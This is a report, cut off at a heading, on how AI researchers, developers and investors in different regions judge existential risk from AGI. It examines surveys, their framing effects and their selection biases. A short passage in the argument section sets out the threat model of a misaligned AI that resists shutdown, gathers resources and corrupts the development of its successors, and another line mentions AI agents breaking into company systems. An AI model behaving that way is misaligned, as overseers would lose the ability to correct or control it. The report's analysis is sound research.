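# How AI developers and investors in different regions view existential risk from AGI

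## The groups, the places and the terms

Existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the possibility that AI able to match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive work will end humanity or permanently deprive it of control over its future. A few researchers have debated this risk for decades, and company heads, politicians and investors have joined them since about 2023. Journalists often divide the participants by region, describing those in the San Francisco Bay Area as alarmed, those in China as indifferent and those in continental Europe as sceptical. This division may be accurate, but differences in employers, financial interests and the wording of questions could produce much the same pattern.

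Region alone does not explain how developers and investors view existential risk from AGI. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the American AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. In the same week, Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the American firm S&P, said in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) that the question of whether a company might end civilisation did not really come up in his meetings.

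### What the words mean

People define AGI differently, and their answers to questions about it can depend on the definition they use. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, means a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes this definition for leaving out physical tasks such as walking. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires a system to match a well-educated adult, and scores machines from 0% to 100% on test batteries that psychologists use on people. A system with enormous knowledge but poor long-term memory does not meet that standard, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the models of 2025 fell short in this way. Two people who disagree about how near AGI is may therefore still agree about what existing systems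 can do.

Some surveys use the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead of AGI, but its definition also varies. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Later surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, set a much higher bar by requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

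Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in almost every field. One proposed way to reach it is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the design step has to repeat, and he allows for cases where the gains soon stop. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reserve the term for an acceleration that produces years of advances in months or less.

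Much of the dispute over whether this could happen is about the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues write as *r*. Better AI adds to the automated research workforce, but each further advance is harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added workforce and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace holds steady, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. If those held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

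That conclusion depends heavily on the condition that "nothing else got in the way". Experiments need computing power, and if they need proportionally more of it as the largest models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not set off an explosion. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to settle this. Some observers doubt that anything so dramatic is under way. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they regard AI's use in AI research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

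Existential risk covers more than extinction. The AI Impacts question, which *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reuses, also includes "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so it would count if people survived but never again decided anything important. A person's estimate of the probability of such an outcome is their p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating it. The published figures also describe different events. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" but gave no date. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates ranging from 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy,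 to effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks.

### The argument, for and against

The case for the risk begins with the companies' aim of building systems that outdo people at most cognitive work, including AI research. Nobody yet has a reliable way to make such a system pursue what its makers intend. A misaligned system, one whose aims differ from its makers', would have reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, because both help with almost any aim, and it would be better than people at planning and persuasion. Chan and colleagues add that researchers who hand AI research over to AI lose the expertise to notice when it goes wrong, and that a misaligned system could corrupt the development of its successors. Sceptics deny that these steps follow from one another. They argue that a system can be good at cognitive work without any drive to take control,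 and that intelligence does not remove physical obstacles. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that building a pathogen depends on getting sequence, temperature and order right, and that failure is more likely than success. His point makes one route to extinction less likely. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a more basic objection, that a claim nobody can prove or disprove is not scientific. If she is right, nobody should be quoting percentages for the risk.

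### Who, and where

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, or a member of its technical staff. "AI researcher" is a much broader label that covers anyone who publishes research in the field, most of whom have never worked for a frontier developer. Investors put capital into AI companies. Sarma and Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence, who told Axios that the focus was on revenue, are analysts, so their remarks are evidence about what investors ask, and only indirectly about what investors believe. Commentators argue about AI in public without building or funding it. Many people fit more than one of these labels. Elon Musk has funded one frontier developer, founded another and commented on all of them, and Anton Korinek, a co-author of Chan's, lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic as his affiliations.

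Most of the leading developers have their headquarters on the west coast of the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, Google and Meta are just south of the city, and Microsoft is near Seattle. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google. In China, DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou, while ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu are in Beijing. Mistral, the best-known developer in continental Europe, is in Paris.

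Capital is harder to assign to a region. American technology companies and venture funds supply much of it, but the Japanese group SoftBank and state-backed funds from the Gulf have also put large sums into American developers. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on Nasdaq, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026). People almost anywhere can buy listed shares.

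The word "region" is also ambiguous. Suppose an engineer called Mei took her first degree in Beijing and now works in London for Google DeepMind, whose parent company is in California. A study that classifies people by where they studied counts her as Asian, one that uses place of work counts her as British or European, and one that uses company headquarters counts her as American. All three methods are in use. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, groups respondents by where they did their undergraduate study. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, whose "respondents" are 241 AI models, groups them by the region of the company that built them. When a study groups people by where they studied, a gap between Asian and American answers might reflect schooling or upbringing.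 It would be poor evidence about the staff of Chinese companies, since many people who studied in China work in California.

### What can count as evidence of belief

Researchers can almost never survey every developer or investor, so nearly all the evidence comes from people who chose to answer, sign or speak. If these people differ from those who did not, the evidence has a selection effect, which a large sample does not correct. A poll of ten thousand people is still skewed if those who are uninterested in the risk or dismiss it tend not to respond.

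Surveys ask many people the same questions, which makes groups comparable. But they record only a reaction to the wording, perhaps a hurried one, and usually without reasons. Different questions can also produce a different picture. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers what kept them up at night and found "a very different story" from the headlines about doom.

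For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviews show how individual researchers reason from premises to conclusions, but the sample is far too small to estimate what share of any country agrees with them.

People who speak publicly about existential risk choose their timing and audience, and may gain from the message. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, told Gulf News, for *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, that such talk helps frontier labs recruit certain types of people. That explanation fits some speakers better than others. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September warnings, left two months before his equity would have vested, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an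 extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. A statement that costs the speaker money is better evidence that the speaker is sincere, but not that the speaker is right. Company documents are harder to interpret. Anthropic's share prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but securities law requires companies to disclose what could go wrong, so the mention doesn't show how likely the company thinks those risks are. Silence is the weakest evidence, because a quiet employee may be unworried or may fear an employer or a government.

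### From small circles to company heads

In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. According to his summary, which Müller and Bostrom reproduce, about half of those who answered on the risk of a "takeover" of human affairs called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge returned to Good's idea in 1993. By the mid-2000s two small organisations were dedicated to the subject: the Singularity Institute in the Bay Area, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005.

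In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and his colleague Vincent Müller surveyed four groups of experts: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

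| Group | Replies | On balance bad (mean) | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 13% | 18% |

The overall 18% depends a good deal on who replied. Participants in the AGI conferences were the most likely to reply and gave the highest figure, while nine in ten of the Greek researchers did not answer. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who replied, would lower the mean to roughly 12%, though this assumes that the non-respondents in each group held the same views as those who replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.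 Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reconsider and got three more replies. They found no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but acknowledged that the sample was too small to be confident, and they compared only the dates, not the estimates of risk.

The poll is also an early example of why regional differences are hard to infer from such numbers. Greek researchers gave a low figure, 6%, but so did the most-cited authors, among whom Americans were strongly represented, at 8%. Müller and Bostrom describe the split as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, although they also say that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. The two worried groups had both attended conferences organised or hosted by the pollsters, so prior interest in the subject seems at least as good an explanation as profession or place.

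The concern soon reached people who ran companies. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and the next year Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in San Francisco, with safety among its stated purposes. In 2016 Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Paul Christiano, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Amodei and several OpenAI colleagues left to start Anthropic in 2021. Because the Bay Area people who worried about AI and the founders of some of its leading AI companies moved in overlapping circles, it is hard to separate the influence of the place from that of the people who met there. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence public warning about extinction.

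## Surveys that ask researchers for a probability of catastrophe

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has used the Expert Survey on Progress in AI to try to measure researchers' opinions about the risk of catastrophe from AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Many of the percentages that journalists attribute to "AI researchers" come from her results. In the 2023 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia put the risk higher than those who took theirs in North America or Europe, the opposite of what the usual description of these regions suggests.

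### Four rounds of one survey

For each survey round, AI Impacts collects the names of people who have recently published at leading AI venues and writes to them individually. It drew names from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and from six venues from 2023 on. Grace and colleagues found about 20,000 email addresses for the 2023 round. They kept the invitation vague so that people who worry about AI would not be especially likely to accept. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The paid group replied much more often, so they offered $50 to everyone.

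*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first round, in which AI Impacts asked only about "extremely bad" outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), with human extinction as the example. The later risk figures in this table come from a more direct question about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

| Round | Replies | Response rate | Median risk | Mean risk | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
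|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | – | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% | 15.7% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 16.2% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 10% | 18.3% | 2042 |

AI Impacts collected the newest answers in the series in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so they predate developments in AI in 2025 and 2026. The number in the title is smaller than the number of replies because the team removed people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian business news site.

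### The wording of the questions

Every respondent gives an opinion on catastrophe twice. One question uses the five-outcome format of Müller and Bostrom's poll. At the end of the survey they answer one of three direct questions, which AI Impacts assigns at random. These are the 2023 results:

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming it exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
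| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second and third rows cannot both be right. Losing control of AI is one of several ways in which AI advances could end humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together, yet the people who answered the narrower question gave higher numbers. The difference between the two averages is large enough that it would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 answers had the same pattern. This is probably because a specific story is easier to picture than a general category, and people judge things to be more likely when they can picture them easily. Psychologists have known about this error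 since the 1980s, and machine learning experts evidently make it too.

The mean in the first row is surprisingly low, at little more than half of what the direct questions produced. "Extremely bad" is, if anything, a broader category than extinction or permanent disempowerment, and respondents can assume that HLMI arrives, so the answers should be higher. Having to fill in five boxes probably lowers them, since someone who would otherwise write 60% has to leave room for four other outcomes.

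The choice of question can nearly double the mean or double the median, even when the same population answers in the same month. Any comparison between regions has to account for this effect.

Grace also acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody knows what respondents have in mind when they answer. Some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction, and she suspects that extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. A headline about a "5% chance of extinction" therefore overstates what respondents said.

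### How a median doubles

The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but this doesn't necessarily mean that researchers' views changed sharply. A median is only the middle answer, and a few changed answers can move it a lot. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.2%. If the middle researcher changes her answer to 10%, the median doubles, while the mean rises only to 14.2%.

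Much the same thing happened in the real data. People tend to give round numbers, and the 2023 median fell just below the large group who answered 10% or more, which made up 47% of those who answered the general question. If another 3% of respondents had joined that group, the 2023 median would have been 10% too. Portfolio.hu reports that the group had grown to 51% in 2024, when AI Impacts pooled the answers to all three direct questions. Pooling the 2023 answers the same way gives about 47%.

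A rise of four points is slightly more than chance would normally produce, so something probably changed. Researchers' opinions could have shifted, or the mix of people who replied could have, since the response rate fell by a third between the two rounds.

The spread of the answers is more informative than their middle. The American commentator Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That describes the numbers fairly, but his suggestion that outsiders can learn little from them seems too strong. If three-quarters of the people who publish at the main conferences put the chance of permanent disaster above 1%, then it is false that serious researchers all dismiss the idea, even if their estimates are wrong.

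### What lies behind the numbers

Answers to other questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey show which parts of the argument for existential risk respondents accept, although the survey does not ask them to defend their percentages. One question summarises the argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that an advanced AI system gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. 54% of respondents called this problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. The median respondent also gave roughly even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct.

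Respondents were more doubtful that AI would improve rapidly after HLMI or seek power. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Respondents also judged how likely it was that some AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, such as surprising people or finding unexpected ways to reach a goal. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not. A person with these views would worry about systems doing the wrong thing but still expect to have enough time, and systems compliant enough, to correct most of the problems, which is roughly consistent with a 5% or 10% estimate of catastrophe.

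In the same survey, 55% of respondents said that public concern about future AI risks comes "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. That opinion is compatible with a 5% estimate, but it helps to explain why researchers who privately admit to some risk can sound dismissive in public.

### Respondents who studied in Asia

In 2023, the median answer to the direct extinction questions was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia, and 5% among both those who took it in North America and those who took it in Europe. The question with five outcomes gives more detail. Its figures are medians, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

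| Outcome, assuming HLMI exists | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The respondents who had studied in Asia were thus more hopeful than the others and, on the direct questions, also more worried. These views are consistent, because someone who expects HLMI to be more powerful can give more probability to both extremes. For example, a researcher who thinks HLMI will matter about as much as the internet has might put 5% on an extremely good outcome, 5% on an extremely bad one and 90% on everything in between, while one who thinks it will transform the world for better or worse might put 20% on each extreme. Among respondents in general, Grace and colleagues found that 64% gave some probability to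 both extremes, and that nearly half of those who thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones still gave at least 5% to extremely bad ones.

Respondents from Asia seem to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner. In the 2016 round, those who had studied in Asia thought HLMI would take about 30 years to arrive, while those who had studied in North America thought it would take about 74, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The difference persisted in the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2023, respondents from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. The gap has probably narrowed, although the 2016 figures compare Asia only with North America.

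These dates depend on how the question is asked, which shows how loosely respondents hold their forecasts. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. The team assigned the methods at random, so the choice of method cannot have produced the difference between regions.

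Earlier dates may also explain why the regional gap in risk estimates appears on the direct questions but not on the question with five outcomes. Respondents to the five-outcome question are told to assume that HLMI will exist, and their median for "extremely bad" is 5% in every region. The direct questions don't include that instruction. Suppose two researchers agree that HLMI, once built, would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that nothing weaker could cause one. If the first is 90% sure that somebody will build it and the second is only 50% sure, they should answer 9% and 5%. Their answers differ only because they disagree about whether HLMI will be built. The published medians fit this explanation but don't prove it, and it doesn't account for the large effects of question format.

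The size of the regional gap is uncertain, for the reason the five-answer example illustrates. The appendix to the 2023 preprint gives each region's median but not its mean or the share of people who answered 10% or more. The gap between Asia and the other two regions might be as small as the one between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, or much larger. Grace and colleagues write only that region affected the answers "somewhat".

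It is also unclear whom the result describes. "Asia" combines China, India, Japan, South Korea and the rest of the continent, and many of these respondents no longer work there. All of them had published at international venues that work in English. A researcher at a Beijing company who publishes mostly in Chinese, or doesn't publish, could not have been invited.

Even so, the result casts some doubt on the idea that people from Asia are unconcerned about existential risk. That idea is based largely on public statements by company heads and officials, and on reported scepticism among Chinese researchers in interviews. AI Impacts promised respondents anonymity, so they could report a 10% chance of catastrophe even if their employer or government would not welcome talk of it. This might explain why the survey results differ from what people say in public and in interviews, but nobody has shown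 that it does.

### The people who did not reply

In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts wrote to did not take part. The true share of researchers who would give at least 10% on the general question could in principle be anywhere from 7%, if all the nonrespondents would have answered below 10%, to 92%, if they would all have answered 10% or more.

Neither extreme is believable, and AI Impacts offers several reasons to think the actual distortion is modest. About 95% of people who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because they objected to the extinction questions. Only about one in ten said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many committed safety researchers can be in the sample.

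Grace's best evidence against selection bias comes from respondents who said they had given the subject little or no thought. Their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. People who had barely considered the subject seem unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey to raise an alarm about it. This doesn't show that non-respondents agree with respondents, but it makes it unlikely that a concerned minority produced the 5% figure by responding at a higher rate.

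The median answer among people who had thought a lot about the subject was 9%. This could mean that thinking about the subject makes people more worried, or that people who are already worried think about it more, and Grace and colleagues do not claim to know which. Two of their tables are also inconsistent about this group. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, which implies a median above 10%, while in the other the median for people who had "thought more" is 5%. If both tables describe the same people, at least one contains a mistake.

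People who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Those who did respond gave higher risk estimates, so their underrepresentation slightly lowers the overall figure. This bias is the opposite of the exaggeration that critics usually suspect in a survey from Berkeley.

### The dispute over framing

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among those who declined to take part in the 2023 survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions came from the point of view of people who already believed in an existential danger. His objection combines two complaints, that such questions lead respondents towards a worry they might never have raised, and that they drive away people like him,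 so the answers come disproportionately from those who find the questions sensible.

Grace replies to the first objection that half the respondents considered everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. She adds that people had often assumed nobody who worked in AI was worried, and that the only way to test this was to ask. Both points are reasonable, but neither fully answers the objection. A person who has never estimated the chance of human extinction will still give a number if a form has a space for one, and may have come up with it on the spot. When the University College London team let researchers name their own concerns, very few chose existential risk. Asking directly is a better way to find out whether people reject the possibility than how much they think about it.

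The second complaint is easier to quantify. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Twelve did, out of tens of thousands, and two of them mentioned not wanting to encourage the consequences they expected from such research. Grace treats this as a hint that perhaps one non-respondent in ten stays away because of an opinion, though she thinks even that is unlikely. If one in ten did, all of them would have answered 0%, and the remaining non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share of researchers giving 10% or more in 2023 would fall from 47% to 43%. Boycotts like Dietterich's could shift the median, but answers of 10% or more would still be common unless boycotts were far more frequent than anyone has suggested.

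A more serious problem is that estimates can depend on how the question is asked. In an experiment with college graduates, Ezra Karger and colleagues told some participants the odds of a few unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". These participants gave estimates almost a million times lower than those who filled in a percentage. If AI researchers behave the same way, a median of 5% may be mostly due to the percentage scale.

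Grace finds this implausible. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and she cannot see how they would arrive at 5%. She also points out that people who have thought hard about AI, and so have presumably compared it with other dangers, give higher figures than people who have not. Her first argument is persuasive against the idea that respondents have a tiny number in mind but don't write it down. It is weaker if they have no number in mind and base their idea of a small one on the form.

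Other surveys, several of them listed by Grace and colleagues, support the view that the figure depends on who asks and how. In 2019 another team asked NeurIPS and ICML authors the five-outcome question, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. In a 2022 survey of people who publish on computational linguistics, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. When Karger's team asked for the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, AI experts gave a median of 3%, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, gave 0.38%. Those two groups answered the same question in the same tournament and differed by a factor of eight, compared with a factor of two between Asia and North America.

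### The people who build the most advanced systems

The AI Impacts survey reaches fewer people at frontier developers than it once would have. The 2024 round drew its names from published papers, and the leading companies now publish less at the venues the survey uses. Portfolio.hu reports that the survey team considers these companies' staff under-represented.

In 2023, survey respondents in industry and academia had the same median on the direct questions, 5%. But "industry" includes everyone who does machine learning for a bank, a carmaker or a hospital supplier, and a few dozen people from OpenAI or Google DeepMind could hold quite different views without moving the median. The survey therefore cannot establish whether the people closest to the most powerful systems are more or less alarmed than their colleagues elsewhere.

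The gap also complicates regional comparisons. If companies in California have cut back on publishing more than companies in Hangzhou or Paris, a larger share of the North American answers comes from university researchers. Some of the apparent difference between continents could then reflect where respondents work.

### Regional and international panels

Polls confined to one region avoid some of these problems, but they are usually small. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts in November 2026. Even with a random sample of that size, if half of the respondents hold some view, the true share could easily be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Newspapers also seldom choose experts at random, since journalists tend to know the people who already speak about a subject.

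The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a Delphi study, in which 272 experts from 37 countries answered the same questions in several rounds and saw the group's answers between rounds. The panel covered more countries than most polls do, but it averaged about seven people per country, too few to compare one country with another. Repeated rounds also tend to bring opinions closer together, so a Delphi study is better at finding common ground than at measuring initial disagreement.

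The percentages in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* should not be compared with those of AI Impacts, because the MIT study's "catastrophe" is far milder than extinction. An expert could think such an event quite likely and still rule out the end of humanity. The study also distinguishes how much contact a group has with AI systems from how badly it would suffer if something went wrong, and it divides responsibility for a risk into the duty to act, the ability to act and the part played in causing the harm.

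## Surveys that ask about worries, benefits and pace

The median respondents to the AI Impacts surveys put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 10%, but a person can believe that and still worry more about other things. In 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers to name their biggest worry about AI, and only about one in thirty named existential risk. Other pollsters have asked whether AI will do more good than harm, or whether its development should slow down. Hardly any of them have published answers by country, so much of the regional evidence comes from a poll of students in Beijing, few of whom are developers.

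### What researchers name first

The UCL team found its respondents through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) identified about 165,000 people who had written 43,325 AI papers from January 2020 to February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. They chose arXiv partly because researchers in companies and the public sector use it, although 77% of the final respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The team offered no payment and ran the survey in English only, from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

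O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6% for the UCL survey, but that counts all 7,595 people who started it. Only 5,318 finished, or 5.3% of those invited, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3%. AI Impacts, which paid its respondents, got 15% in 2023. The low response rate is therefore at least as strong a reason to distrust the UCL figures as the AI Impacts figures. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who answer such questions are unlikely to be typical.

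Of the 4,260, 3,718 wrote something in reply to the question about their greatest worry. The team tried to sort the answers with software, found the results unhelpful, and read them all instead. They gave each answer up to three labels from a list of about fifty. These are some of the categories:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
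| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, though its position depends partly on how the coders defined their categories. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. AI Impacts would count permanent and severe disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, but the UCL team put disempowerment in a separate category. Combining the answers about existential risk, alignment and control, superintelligence, disempowerment and general unsafety would give a total of at most 12%, slightly more than malicious use. The actual total would be a little lower because some answers have more than one of these labels.

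Merging categories also raises the count for concerns about how people use AI, since nearly a quarter of all answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The 3% in the headlines understates how many researchers worry most about advanced AI getting out of control, but even by a generous count, nearly nine in ten worry most about something else.

### How a 5% risk can be nobody's main worry

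These results don't contradict a median estimate of 5% or 10%. A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will end in catastrophe this century and be certain that criminals are already using it to defraud pensioners. If a survey has room for only one worry, she may well write "fraud". A colleague who thinks catastrophe is impossible could write the same word, so the answer doesn't reveal how likely either of them thinks catastrophe is.

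In a small survey from October 2026, the same people gave both kinds of answer. Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* But when asked to choose the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people, 28.2% structural effects such as the concentration of power, and only 20.4% misaligned AI, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. The questions cover different time spans, so some respondents may expect the catastrophe later. However, the contrast can't be due to differences in who replied, as it could be between the UCL and AI Impacts surveys.

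The combination is still odd, because a 5% chance of human extinction outweighs almost any amount of fraud or misinformation if each harm's likelihood is multiplied by its severity. The UCL answers fit two explanations. The 5% may come from the form rather than a real belief, or people may not worry in proportion to expected harm. For example, a fifty-year-old in Britain or the United States has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of dying before sixty, but most fifty-year-olds would probably name money, work or their children as their main worry, even if they knew and believed that figure.

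O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts survey because it treats researchers as forecasters and leaves little room for other ways of thinking about risk. That is a fair criticism, since people use the survey to describe what the field is worried about. But the UCL team has its own point of view. They call existential risks speculative and interpret the answers as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal technology". Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. She also noticed that the language of existential risk seems to have spread from a Silicon Valley niche into the mainstream, which fits the team's interpretation less well.

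The answers are also from mid-2024, before AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026 and Anthropic staff gave the warnings that followed. Nobody has repeated the question since.

### Belief in AGI, employer and country

The UCL team also asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining AGI; 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. These rates probably cover existential risk alone, because including alignment would give a higher total than they imply. Hype worried 10% of those who disagreed and 2% of those who agreed.

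A person who doubts that AGI will ever exist has little reason to fear it. But even among those who believed AGI was inevitable, nineteen out of twenty named some other worry. Believers were also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

Karanam found that about the same share of academics and industry researchers named existential risk. Industry researchers were more likely to worry about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and to think that the public worries too much about AI. If commercial interest makes people play down the danger, one would expect a gap on existential risk as well, but the number of industry researchers who named it was very small, and the sample is weak evidence about frontier developers in particular.

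A comparison between countries would be more useful here, and the sample seems large enough for one. The 3,765 people who gave their country of work listed 92 countries. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom, 8% in China and 29% in the European Union. But O'Donovan and colleagues tested whether worries varied with gender, sector, optimism, belief in AGI and views of the public, not whether they varied with country. They made one geographical check, because they wanted to compare researchers with the British public, and found that the views of researchers in Britain on the major issues did not differ substantially from those of other researchers.

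Breaking down the existential-risk answers by country would probably be of limited use. About 300 of the 3,765 respondents (8%) were in China, and if they named existential risk at the average rate, ten of them would have done so. With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 6%. The sample could give more precise estimates for common answers, such as those on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, but it would still cover only people in China who publish in English and were willing to fill in an English questionnaire.

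### Optimists who want regulation

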